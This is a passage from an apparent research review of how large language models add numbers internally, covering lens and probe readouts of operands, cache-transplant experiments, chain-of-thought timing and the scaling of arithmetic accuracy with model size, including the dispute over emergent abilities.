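The figure for the sum is the least informative. The model answered all these questions correctly, and layer 59 comes just before the output, so the lens mostly detects an answer the model is about to give. The operands are better evidence because the model never writes them. They peak at almost the same depth but at different positions, as they would if the model recalled them in parallel.

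The Jacobian lens found each value at the same layer and position as the logit lens, with accuracies within 2 points. This is a useful check, although both lenses detect only what a model encodes in a form close to its output vocabulary. Most of these measurements used a version of DeepSeek V3 with its weights rounded to 4 bits. Repeating them at the model's original precision gave similar results, except that the second operand peaked four positions later.

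Without dots, the model has few positions after the question. Both operands are then only weakly readable at the answer position and don't separate clearly, but the sum is still easy to read when the model answers correctly. With ten dots, Kimi K2 encodes the operands and the sum in an arrangement similar to DeepSeek V3's.

### Both operands, but no sum

When DeepSeek V3 got a two-fact sum wrong, its activations usually still contained the operands. That the sum didn't rank first at the answer position is no surprise, because the model was about to write a different number there. The filler positions give a fairer comparison. For each question, Brauer and colleagues added up the lens scores at these positions over the second half of the layers, subtracted what was common to all questions, and ranked the numbers. These are the results with ten dots:

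| | DeepSeek V3, right | DeepSeek V3, wrong | Kimi K2, right | Kimi K2, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both operands in the top two | 34.0% | 55.4% | 72.4% | 81.8% |
| Sum in the top two | 21.7% | 2.0% | 11.2% | 0.7% |
| Sum in the top ten | 54.1% | 15.3% | 46.4% | 14.0% |

The operands are easier to find when the answer is wrong. Brauer and colleagues explain that when the sum is in one of the top two places, the operands can't both be there. This accounts for almost the whole difference in Kimi K2. Leaving out the cases where the sum took a place, both operands were in the top two for about 82% of right answers and 82% of wrong ones. For DeepSeek V3, the figures are 43% of right answers and 57% of wrong ones, so the sum's presence in the top two explains only part of the gap.

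Either way, poor recall can't be the main reason for these errors, since the model has both numbers and doesn't combine them. The lens can't show why, because the sum would be missing whether the operands never reached the same position in time or they did and the addition failed. The sum was absent from the top ten in about half of the right answers too, so models must often form it only at the answer position, or at the dots in a form that the lens misses.

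The failures are also evidence that these models don't merely recall whole sums, since recall would not explain why the separate operands appear in most of the failures.

### Moving the dots from one question to another

Brauer and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek V3 uses what it encodes at the filler dots by copying the cache entries for those dots from one question into another. If the model uses them, putting the entries from tungsten plus carbon (74 + 6 = 80) into a question about iron plus carbon (26 + 6 = 32) should make the answer 80 more likely.

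They did this for pairs of questions that the model answered correctly, using 50 dots, which made 53 filler positions in all. They also transplanted only the positions where the lens could find the operand that differed between the two questions, and then only the remaining positions.

| Operand that differed | Positions transplanted | Places gained by the source's answer | Full swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
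| First | All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| First | 12 where the lens finds it | 65 | 4.4% |
| First | The other 41 | 12 | 0.0% |
| Second | All 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Second | 16 where the lens finds it | 49 | 1.1% |
| Second | The other 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

A full swap means that the model gave the source's answer. The column before it shows how far that answer rose in the model's ranking of next tokens. When the first operand differed, the answer rose from 88th place to 18th. Two atomic numbers up to 100 have fewer than 200 possible totals, so an arbitrary total might rank around 88th. The rise to 18th is a clear improvement, though many tokens still rank higher.

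Almost all of the effect comes from the positions where the lens detects the operand. The other positions have very little effect even though there are many more of them, which is good evidence that the lens detects something the model uses.

The one-fact task gave somewhat more full swaps. With 100 dots, the source's answer rose from 96th place to 11th, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. This rose to 22% when the model had answered the source question correctly and the other question wrongly. Most transplants still failed to produce the new answer. One likely reason is that the answer position can still read the original question directly from the prompt, so the model has evidence for both 26 and 74.

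Even a full swap doesn't show whether the model computed a new sum or copied the source question's total, because the two questions in a pair share the operand that isn't being tested. In the example, 80 is both the new sum and the source question's answer.

The first operand appears early in the filler dots and the sum mainly near the end, which makes it somewhat less likely that the answer is a copied total. But a transplant replaces a position's entries in every layer, including any trace of the sum. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the answer depends on the dots, and on particular dots for each operand, than that the model adds the operands encoded there.

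### Operands that the model has to calculate

A model sometimes also needs an operand that it has never stored. In the equations task, the prompt defines variables with nonsense names, such as *bec* = 50 and *cad* = 2*bec* − 21, and then asks for the value of an expression such as 2*cad* − 29. The model has to go from 50 to 100, 79, 158 and finally 129. Of these numbers, only 50 is in the prompt.

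Dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task from 31.1% to 61.0%. Brauer and colleagues then looked for each number among the top five at the filler positions, pooling several kinds of filler and using only right answers:

| Step in the example | Found in the top five |
|---|---|
| 50, stated in the prompt | 22% |
| 100 | 42% |
| 79, the value of *cad* | 95% |
| 158 | 86% |
| 129, the answer | 65% |

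The stated number, 50, was the hardest to find in the activations at the filler. It should have been among the easiest if those activations mostly held copies of numbers from the prompt. The model can always retrieve the 50 from the prompt, but it has to store the 79 somewhere because the prompt does not state it.

With 25 dots, the steps appear in the same order of depth as without filler but are spread over more positions, as we would expect given the fixed number of layers. The cache transplants worked here too, though less often. On 409 pairs of questions that differed in the value of the middle variable, the transplant changed the answer 34.7% of the time but produced the source's answer only 6.4% of the time, so most of the changes only disrupted the calculation.

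*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* follows a similar chain through a single forward pass of Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger commercial model than Haiku. Given the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the model correctly answered 49. The calculation requires 21 and then 42, so the last addition is 42 + 7, and the prompt doesn't state the 42.

The researchers tracked the rank of all three numbers with the Jacobian lens at the last position. None was visible in the first third of the layers. They then rose together and began to separate at about layer 71, on a scale where 100 is the end of the network. The number 21 reached the top rank first, 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 got there only in the final layers. The study reports that activation patching, which doesn't rely on the lens, identified the same depths as the ones that matter for the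 computation. This supports the order of the steps, but it doesn't show that the later layers read 21 from the particular direction that the lens uses for "21".

Claude Sonnet 4.5 can do some of this while writing about something else. The same researchers asked it to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the last layers the rest of the word. Without an instruction to think about a calculation, such results almost never appeared in the lens.

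### Why swapping number words often failed

Another result in the workspace study points the other way. The experiment tested whether many different computations in the model can use the same encoded concept. It used prompts about France's capital, language, continent and so on, and swapped the lens directions for France and China. The model then often answered as if the prompt had been about China.

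The swaps covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each. The predicted answer became the most likely in 76 of 192 swaps, and in 101 when the strength of the swap was doubled. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. If every later computation used a direction for "seven", replacing it with the direction for "three" should have worked about as well as replacing one country with another.

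The researchers offer two explanations. The model may compute with small integers outside the workspace, their term for the set of representations that the lens can find. Or it may encode these integers in the workspace, but in directions that don't match the lens directions for the number words. Both explanations fit the finding that those lens directions were only weakly active in the unmodified model.

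The second explanation seems plausible given how other models encode numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark needed nine dimensions to describe a two-digit operand in GPT-J, most of them for positions on circles. If Claude uses anything similar, exchanging two directions would change only part of the number. To test this, one could find a subspace that controls the number in one kind of question, then swap its contents in the other three without further fitting. If the swap still worked, the number would be available to many computations, and the lens would have identified the wrong directions.

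Number swaps did work in another experiment in the study. The researchers showed the model a passage broken into lines and asked how long the lines were. For one passage, it answered 46. When they replaced the lens directions for all numbers in the forties with those for the sixties, the answer changed to 65. When they asked only for the number's first letter, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The swap worked reliably across eleven passages, none of which stated the line length.

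However, when the model was just continuing a passage, the same swap did not change where it broke the line, although it needs the length for that too. A model can evidently use a number without relying on the representation it uses to report that number. So when the lens finds 74 or 21 during a sum, it is a sign that the model has worked out the number, but the addition may depend on a different encoding of it.

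### When the model can write out its steps

In all of these experiments, the model had to finish the calculation before it wrote anything useful. The timing changes considerably when the model writes out its reasoning. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, studied problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", in which every value is a single digit. The models wrote their reasoning in a fixed format, first B = 2 + 3, then B = 5, then A = 1 + 5 and finally A = 6. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each position, layer and variable, and tested the probes on sums that hadn't occurred in the training problems.

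In nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, no probe could reliably read B or A before the written reasoning began. The best accuracy up to that point was 29% to 67% for B and 18% to 26% for A. Five of the nine models had the same figure for A, 17.8%, which suggests that the probes were just predicting the most common answer. The probes passed 90% only around when the model wrote the value down. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, B became readable at the token just before the model wrote the 5.

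The partial success with B is harder to interpret. The model may have started adding 2 and 3 while reading the problem, but because both numbers are in the text, the probe may be doing some of the adding itself.

Kudo and colleagues then ran patching experiments, mainly on Qwen2.5-7B. They divided the activations into blocks, each covering four layers and one equation, replaced each block with the same block from another problem, and checked whether the model gave the other problem's answer. Patching the written reasoning often changed the final answer, while patching the problem text had little effect. This held broadly across the models, although outside the Qwen family the problem text weakly influenced the value the model wrote for B.

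They conclude that the models haven't worked out the answer in advance and compute it as they write. For these problems that seems right, but the timing depends on the format. When Qwen2.5-7B had to answer without any steps, more of the work showed up earlier:

| Value | Steps written out: before the output | No steps: before the output | No steps: from the start of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
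| B | 50.5% | 69.1% | 79.2% |
| A | 17.9% | 40.8% | 80.7% |

The model got 77.8% of the problems right in this format, so the probes in the last column did about as well as the model. The model can apparently compute B and then A internally, but mostly doesn't if it will get to write B down first. In another experiment, the problem included a third variable that wasn't needed for the answer, and probes never read its value with more than 44% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B, so the model seems to do little arithmetic before it has to.

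Brauer and colleagues saw the same change of timing in DeepSeek V3, a far larger model. When it wrote out its steps on the equations task, each value became readable just before the model wrote it. With dots, the values had to appear before the answer, and they were readable by then.

### Could the model be copying?

Writing out steps also changes the kind of sum the model has to do. Once it has written B = 5, it can copy the operand from the text. Kudo and colleagues tested this by looking at the 5 in "A = 1 + 5". If the model worked out B again, patching the written equation B = 2 + 3 should change the 5. Patching that equation had almost no effect, but patching B = 5 did change it, so the model probably takes the number from its own text. A correct answer after written reasoning is therefore good evidence that the model can follow the steps, but little evidence that it can add an operand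 that exists only in its activations.

Copying may also cause some mistakes. In several problems that Llama 3.2 3B got wrong, the probes could read the right value of B shortly before the model wrote a wrong one (in one case, 0 instead of 4). Kudo and colleagues suggest that the model may encode digits it has computed close to digits from the input and confuse the two, but they leave this for later work.

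Copying from the prompt is a much weaker explanation of the lens results for sums of atomic numbers, but some prompts still contain numbers that could mislead a readout. Counting filler contains every operand up to the point where it stops, so finding a 6 there doesn't mean much by itself. Subtracting the average over all questions helps, because the filler is the same each time, and using dots as filler avoids the problem. In the one-fact task, the question states the second number, and the lens picks it up. When the recalled number wasn't among the top two, the stated one ranked first in 39–69% of cases. The two-fact task with dots is the cleanest version because neither operand is in the question or the filler. The lens still finds both.

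However, the open models whose internals Brauer and colleagues examined all have at least 671 billion parameters. A smaller model might rely much more on numbers it can copy, and a correct answer to "36 + 59 =" wouldn't show whether it did.

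## How accuracy on sums changes with model size

Adding two recalled numbers is still hard for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. In 2020, adding two numbers written in the prompt was hard for every version of GPT-3 except the largest. OpenAI trained eight versions, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports how many of 2,000 random sums each one got exactly right. The prompt contained 50 solved examples, and the model had to answer immediately. The table shows five of the eight:

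| Parameters | Two digits | Three digits | Four digits | Five digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% | under 10% | under 10% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% | under 10% | under 10% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.9% | under 10% | under 10% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% | under 10% | under 10% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% | 25.5% | 9.3% |

(The 80.4% comes from the paper's tables. Its text gives 80.2%.)

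Accuracy on two-digit sums rose by only 10 percentage points between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, then by 44 points when the size doubled. Accuracy on three-digit sums rose most with the last increase in size. That increase was 13-fold, with no model in between, so the data can't show whether the improvement was sudden or spread over that range.

Accuracy also depends on the prompt. The 13-billion-parameter model solved 15.4% of two-digit sums with no examples, 73.0% with one example and 55.5% with 50. The largest model solved 34.2% of three-digit sums with no examples, and *a survey on GPT-3* (2022) lists its accuracy on five-digit sums without examples as 0.65%. Some of the difference between models may therefore come from how well they recognize the task rather than how well they add.

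### A sudden ability or a strict score

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) uses results like these to argue that some abilities are emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them, larger models have them, and nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper lists three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, and four- and five-digit problems at 175 billion.

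These sizes depend on the model as well as the task. On another arithmetic test, which mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, GPT-3's accuracy rose clearly above zero at 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion to do the same. The standard for emergence is also lenient, since GPT-3 got only 8.4% of three-digit additions right at the size where the ability supposedly emerged.

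Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the scoring creates the jump. Exact-match accuracy counts an answer as right only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability *q*, and errors in different digits are independent, then its exact-match accuracy on an answer with *L* digits is

$$\text{exact match} = q^{L}$$

For a five-digit answer and *q* = 0.7, this is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 17%. The table adds two other lengths for comparison:

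| Accuracy per digit | Two-digit answer | Five-digit answer | Ten-digit answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 49% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

Raising the accuracy per digit from 50% to 70% adds 14 points to the score on five-digit answers, while raising it from 70% to 90% adds 42 points. A model whose accuracy per digit rises steadily will therefore seem to learn nothing for a long time and then improve very quickly, and the rapid improvement comes later for longer answers. This fits the order in Wei and colleagues' list, where longer sums need larger models.

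According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's answers with token edit distance, which gives partial credit. The improvement on four-digit addition then looked smooth and predictable. They also argued that better statistics make some of the jumps disappear. Low accuracy is hard to measure on a small test. GPT-3's smallest version scored 0.15% on three-digit sums, which is only three correct answers out of 2,000. On a test of 100 sums, a model with a true accuracy of 0.9% would score zero about 40% of the time.

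*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) had already found that, in models of the GPT-3 family, the loss on correct answers to arithmetic questions fell smoothly as size increased. A lower loss means that the model gives those answers more probability. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern on six other tasks, where small models' loss fell with size while their scores stayed near chance. They also acknowledged that exact match can make gradual progress look like emergence.

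So the two sides agree on much of the evidence. Wei and colleagues' remaining objection is that a smooth loss curve doesn't explain why the score rises sharply or let anyone predict the model size at which it will. They add that scores also jump on some multiple-choice tasks, which have no long answers in which small errors could add up. According to the survey, token edit distance may not be a good measure of arithmetic. If each digit is a token and the right answer is 833, then 834 and 133 are equally close by this measure.

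### What remains of GPT-3's jump

The formula can also be run backwards. If a three-digit sum had a three-digit answer with equally hard digits, the accuracy per digit would be the cube root of the exact-match score. For GPT-3, this gives:

| Parameters | Exact match on three-digit sums | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15% | 11% |
| 6.7 billion | 0.9% | 21% |
| 13 billion | 8.4% | 44% |
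| 175 billion | 80.4% | 93% |

Guessing would get about 10% of digits right, so the smallest model is close to chance. A model more than 50 times larger scores 10 points higher, and the next doubling in size adds another 23. On these assumptions, exact-match scoring exaggerates the jump but doesn't account for all of it.

These assumptions are crude, though, because about half of the sums have a four-digit answer and some digits are easier than others. If a small model got the first digit right 60% of the time, because it could estimate the size of the total, and the other two digits 12% of the time, its exact-match score would be 0.9%, but its average accuracy per digit would be 28% instead of 21%. The true curve could be smoother than it appears in the table. Measuring digit accuracy directly at each size would settle this better than calculating it from exact-match scores.

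The formula also has limits when applied to sums of different lengths within one model. The largest GPT-3 has an implied accuracy per digit of 93% on three-digit sums, 71% on four-digit sums and 62% on five-digit sums. If its accuracy per digit had stayed at 93%, it would have solved about 70% of five-digit sums, but it solved 9.3%. Longer sums must therefore make each digit harder to get right, as well as adding more digits. Possible reasons include GPT-3's irregular tokenization and the rarity of long numbers in its training text.

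### When digit errors are not independent

The same per-digit accuracy can produce very different exact-match scores, depending on how the errors are distributed across answers. For five-digit answers with 90% accuracy per digit, the score is 59% if the errors are independent. It is 90% if the errors always occur together, so that an answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong, and 50% if no answer has more than one wrong digit.

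In practice, models make both kinds of error when they add. Most of the wrong answers that Levy and Geva examined had one incorrect digit, but a model that misaligns two long numbers can get many digits wrong at once.

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested how accuracy changes with length over a much wider range. They gave commercial models three kinds of repetitive task: adding two numbers with *N* digits each, shifting every letter of a string along the alphabet, and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. With independent errors at a constant rate, accuracy would decline exponentially with *N*. They fitted a curve that allows a faster decline:

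$$\text{accuracy}(N) = e^{-\beta_0 N \alpha^{N-1}}$$

Here *β₀* is the basic error rate, and *α* determines how quickly the error rate grows with length. When *α* is 1, the curve is the ordinary exponential. The fitted values of *α* were between 1.003 and 1.10, and the ordinary exponential was clearly rejected for all 19 combinations of model and task.

Models are more reliable on short sums than a constant error rate per digit would predict, and their accuracy then falls more abruptly as the sums get longer. Suppose a model gets half of its sums right at 300 digits. With a constant error rate, it would get 71% right at 150 digits and 25% at 600. With the range of curve shapes that Hou and colleagues found, it would get between 73% and 89% right at 150 digits, and between 18% and almost none at 600.

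Hou and colleagues conclude that errors at different positions influence each other. Their data rule out a constant error rate per digit but are weaker evidence for this influence. Independent errors would produce the same curve if each digit were harder to get right in longer numbers, for example because the model has more trouble finding the matching digit in the other operand. One could distinguish the two explanations by checking whether, in problems of the same length, a wrong digit makes the next one more likely to be wrong. Hou and colleagues say that the mechanism is unresolved.

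### How far recent models get

From these curves, Hou and colleagues estimated the number of digits at which each model gets half of its additions right:

| Model | Digits per operand at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 344 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 244 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79 |
| Grok 4 | 73 |

Using other reasonable curves changes these estimates by at most 15%. The models couldn't use a calculator or code, but they weren't limited to immediate answers, so the lengths aren't directly comparable with those in Bie and colleagues' experiment. Each prompt also contained ten problems, which makes the task harder than a single sum of the same length. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may well handle longer sums.

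Size may explain the gap between the two Gemini models, since Flash is the lighter version. But Google doesn't publish their parameter counts, and the two may also differ in training and in how much they reason before answering.

Liu and Ran (2026), in *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, tested newer models on word problems with shorter numbers. Each problem combined between two and six operations, chosen from addition, subtraction and multiplication. The models either wrote out their working in ordinary language or wrote a short program in Lean, a programming language, which a computer then ran. Their built-in reasoning mode was off. These are the numbers of correct answers out of 100 on problems with two operations:

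| Digits per operand | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, written steps | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, program | Qwen3.5-27B, written steps | Qwen3.5-27B, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| 4 | 96 | 97 | 95 | 100 |
| 5 | 93 | 100 | 84 | 99 |
| 6 | 95 | 100 | 73 | 100 |

Qwen3.5-27B loses accuracy steadily as the numbers get longer, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash loses very little. With six operations on six-digit numbers, DeepSeek got 76 answers right using written steps and 94 using programs, while Qwen got 21 and 92. The problems can include multiplication, so both models would probably score higher on addition alone.

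On easy enough sums, model size makes no visible difference. Baeumel and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B both got 100% of a set of simple additions right, so this test can't show whether the larger model adds better. Comparing them would take harder sums, such as those in which a carry has to cross from one token to the next.

### What doubling the parameters does

*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, September 2026) measures the effect of size more systematically. It tests five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 1.5, 7, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made them by training existing Qwen and Llama models to imitate its large reasoning model, R1. The resulting models write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

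In the addition task, the model had to add up *n* whole numbers between 0 and 100, where *n* ranged from 2 to 500. The numbers stayed short and the list got longer. For each size, Laber and colleagues fitted the probability of a correct answer with

$$p(n) = p_\infty + (p_0 - p_\infty)\,e^{-n/\nu}$$

where *p*₀ is the starting accuracy, *p*_∞ is the level at which accuracy settles for very long lists, and *ν* is the characteristic problem size. A larger *ν* means that accuracy declines more slowly. It rose from 26.4 numbers for the smallest model to 363.5 for the largest. Across the five models, it grew roughly as a power of the parameter count *P*:

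$$\nu \propto P^{0.69}$$

Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies *ν* by 2^0.69, or about 1.61. The 95% credible interval for the exponent runs from 0.53 to 0.85, which corresponds to a factor between 1.44 and 1.80. Doubling the characteristic size would take about 2.7 times as many parameters.

The figure of 1.61 applies only to this task and to models that write out their reasoning. It doesn't mean that a model with twice the parameters can add numbers with 1.61 times as many digits. Laber and colleagues also tested models on checking brackets, finding an item in a list, and deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones. In these tasks too, *ν* grew more slowly than the parameter count.

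A smooth law like this can still look like emergence. If accuracy starts at 100% and eventually falls to zero, the fitted values of *ν* give these results:

| Numbers to add | 1.5 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 97% |
| 50 | 15% | 87% |
| 200 | under 0.1% | 58% |

If tested only on lists of 200 numbers, the large model would seem able to add and the small one unable, but on lists of 10 they would seem to differ only in how often they make mistakes.

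We would expect an exponential decline if a model kept a running total and was equally likely to make an error at each addition. In that case, *ν* is roughly the number of additions per error, so the smallest model would make a mistake about once in 26 additions and the largest about once in 364. An exponential decline seems to conflict with Hou and colleagues' finding that accuracy declines faster than exponentially. But the two tasks are different, and Laber and colleagues compared only two exponential curves, which differ in where accuracy settles. They didn't test a curve that gets steeper with length. They also had few informative list lengths for the smallest model, since its accuracy was already low at 50 numbers.

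Among correct answers on the addition task, total output length showed no clear trend with model size. Larger models seem to make fewer errors in a similar amount of working, though this comparison leaves out the long problems that the smaller models failed.

In a recent survey, *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) distinguishes representing numbers from carrying out procedures on them, and argues that the ability to carry out procedures often stops improving as models grow unless the architecture or the training data also change. Laber and colleagues found diminishing returns but no plateau up to 70 billion parameters. However, their models could write out their steps, so Ni might still be right about addition without written steps.

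### What else changes with size

A larger model often differs from a smaller one in more than its parameter count, for example in its tokenizer. In Laber and colleagues' study, the 70-billion-parameter model is built on Llama and the other four on Qwen, which uses a different tokenizer. They acknowledge that this could affect their comparison.

Singh and Strouse avoided the problem by varying how the numbers were tokenized within the same GPT model. Most of their experiments used GPT-3.5, with operands of seven to nine digits, so that each operand took three tokens. Size, training data and fine-tuning were all constant, so the model's trouble with answers longer than either operand, described earlier, can't be an effect of size. But most of the tests used only 90 problems, which at 80% accuracy gives a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so they could detect only large effects.

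Ni notes that several changes to tokenization or architecture greatly help models trained from scratch but often can't be applied to existing models. Comparisons between existing models will therefore usually mix the effects of tokenization with those of other differences, unless the models belong to one family.

Razeghi and colleagues' finding about frequent numbers suggests that the training text matters too. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), another survey, reports that GPT-3 does poorly on large numbers in general but can add some long numbers that probably occur often, such as 12345678 + 87654321. Comparing numbers within one model holds model size constant, but accuracy could correlate with frequency partly because short numbers are both more common and easier to add. A better test would compare common and rare numbers with the same number of digits and the same carries.

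Frequency alone can't explain the differences between the versions of GPT-3, since they all learned from the same amount of text. But a larger model might need fewer examples to learn a number, in which case size would help most on rare numbers. The overall accuracy of each version can't show whether this happened.

Fine-tuning can matter more than size. *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022) reports that DeBERTa, a much smaller model than GPT-3, got nearly 100% of sums right after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples with one to five digits. The largest GPT-3 model got 9.3% of five-digit sums right with 50 examples in its prompt. However, DeBERTa's accuracy was 0% on sums longer than those it was trained on.

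Writing out intermediate steps also changes the size at which models succeed. Wei and colleagues report that, after fine-tuning, it helps with eight-digit addition in models with as few as 40 million parameters. The GPT-3 model at which they say four- and five-digit addition emerges without such steps is more than 4,000 times larger. For word problems, they found that prompting a model to reason step by step helped only from about 68 billion parameters. Studies also differ in how much they let models write. Laber and colleagues allowed up to 75,000 tokens, while Liu and Ran limited written solutions to 256 tokens in their main experiment.

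Tools remove most of the arithmetic from the test. Liu and Ran gave three Qwen3 models problems with six-digit numbers and one worked example, again with 100 problems of each type:

| Qwen3 model | Two operations, written steps | Two operations, program | Six operations, written steps | Six operations, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 32 | 53 | 0 | 4 |
| 1.7 billion | 51 | 89 | 6 | 42 |
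| 8 billion | 68 | 98 | 12 | 85 |

Even when the models wrote programs and a computer did the calculating, the 8-billion-parameter model did far better than the smallest. Some of the gap arose because only 72.6% of the smallest model's programs ran, compared with 99.6% of the largest model's. But in a separate experiment with fine-tuned models, nearly all of the smallest model's programs ran, and its accuracy still fell from 86.5% with two operations to 44.0% with four. Most of its errors came from programs that calculated the wrong thing. Larger models can therefore do better on word problems by choosing the right calculation more often, without being any better at addition.

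The comparisons differ in how well they isolate size:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What else changes or is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 125 million to 175 billion | Tokenizer, amount of training text, prompt, immediate answers | Training compute |
| Llama 3 8B and 70B (Baeumel and colleagues) | Tokenizer, test sums, no fine-tuning | Training compute |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (Laber and colleagues) | Test sums, prompts, written reasoning | Underlying model, and tokenizer for the largest |
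| Qwen3, 0.6 to 8 billion (Liu and Ran) | Questions, worked example, scoring | Skill at setting up the problem |
| Commercial models (Hou and colleagues) | Type of task, no tools | Sizes unpublished; training, tokenizer and reasoning can all differ |

The GPT-3 comparison is the oldest but still one of the cleanest. Even so, its larger models used more training compute as well as more parameters, because a larger model needs more computation to process the same text. Wei and colleagues point out that parameter count and training compute don't always rise together across model families. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as the earlier Gopher, but took about as much compute to train because it learned from more text. To isolate the effect of parameter count on addition, researchers would have to train models of several sizes with the same tokenizer and vary the amount of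 training text independently of size.

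## What changes inside the model as it grows

A larger model might add by a different method, or use the same method and make fewer mistakes. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two. Suppose a model adds on circles and its only errors come from misreading the circle of period 100. Totals that differ by 10 are 0.62 apart on a circle of radius 1, so an error of more than 0.31 towards a neighbour gives a wrong answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.31, the model gets 68% of sums right. A larger model with four times as many neurons doing the same job could halve that noise by averaging, if the neurons' errors are independent. It would then get 95% of sums right using the same method.

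### Encodings in Llama 2 7B and 13B

Zhu and colleagues trained the same probes on the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, and the probes read numbers no better from the larger one. The probes did better on every measure in Mistral 7B, which is about as large as the smaller Llama and better at arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the ability to encode numbers is consistent across sizes but differs between model families.

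This is weak evidence that extra parameters don't improve the encodings. The two Llama models differ in size by less than a factor of two. The probes also predicted logarithms, so they would have missed it if the larger model encoded the last digits more precisely. Zhu and colleagues ran their patching experiments only on Mistral, so they couldn't compare how the two Llama models use what they encode.

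Other comparisons involve models from different families. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite Zhou and colleagues, who found that Fourier features were critical for addition in a fine-tuned GPT-2, a much smaller model than GPT-J, and saw preliminary signs of them in larger models. Juan and colleagues repeated their Gemma4-12B experiments on Ministral-3-14B and again found that text and images share one geometry. These results make it less likely that a finding is peculiar to one model, but they don't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in training data and design.

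### Neurons in smaller and larger models

Nikankin and colleagues apply their bag-of-heuristics account to Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. If the same kinds of rule describe both models, it seems less likely that models switch from shortcuts to a general procedure between those sizes. But wave-based and rule-based mechanisms can receive the same label, so two models with similar labels could still add differently.

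Baeumel and colleagues patched digit neurons in the same two models, which allows a more direct comparison. For every digit, the patches produced the predicted answer about half as often in the 70-billion-parameter model as in the 8-billion-parameter one, although both models add simple numbers reliably.

The larger model may handle digits less separately, or it may work the same way as the smaller one but with more neurons and more backup copies, so that the method finds a smaller part of the mechanism. To distinguish these explanations, one could measure how much of each model's accuracy depends on the selected neurons, then compare patches that account for the same share of accuracy.

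De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of sizes in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. Their 13 models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and included four sizes of Qwen3. The models solved additions and subtractions written in digits or in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English words, 17.9% for Spanish words and 6.8% for Italian words.

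For each model and format, the study estimated which 1% of MLP neurons at the last position mattered most. About a quarter of the neurons in the digit set were also in the English set, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Models with more overlap were more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75.

De Varda and colleagues don't report how overlap changes with size, and the correlation mixes six model families, so their results don't establish that larger models reuse one addition mechanism more widely. Comparing their four Qwen3 models could provide a first check.

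They also patched the selected neurons in all 13 models. For example, they copied activations from "44 + 22 =" into "44 − 22 =" and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards 66, the answer to the addition. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, the shift tended to be larger on problems the model solved. This is good evidence that the neurons affect the answer. But the patch can't show whether the model uses an encoded 44, because it changes only the operator and leaves both operands the same, and by the last position the neurons may already encode the total.

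### Learning order in small networks

Zhao and colleagues varied the size of their small transformers under much tighter control, and the models learned the leading digit first at every size. The 10-million-parameter model has 6 layers, the 20-million-parameter model has 12 layers of the same width, and the 100-million-parameter model has 14 layers that are twice as wide, so neither extra depth nor extra width changed the order in which the digits were learned.

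Zhao and colleagues argue that the training data determine the order in which networks learn the digits. If so, networks with different internal methods could still learn the digits in the same order. The result is better evidence about what makes a digit easy to learn than about how each network adds. Zhao and colleagues suggest combining their analysis with a study of the circuits.

### Silent calculation in Claude

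*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also includes results for Claude models of different sizes on its silent-calculation test, in which a model works out something like 3² − 2 while copying a sentence. A trial counted as a success if the target number ranked first in the Jacobian lens at any layer and position. Successes tended to be more frequent in larger models.

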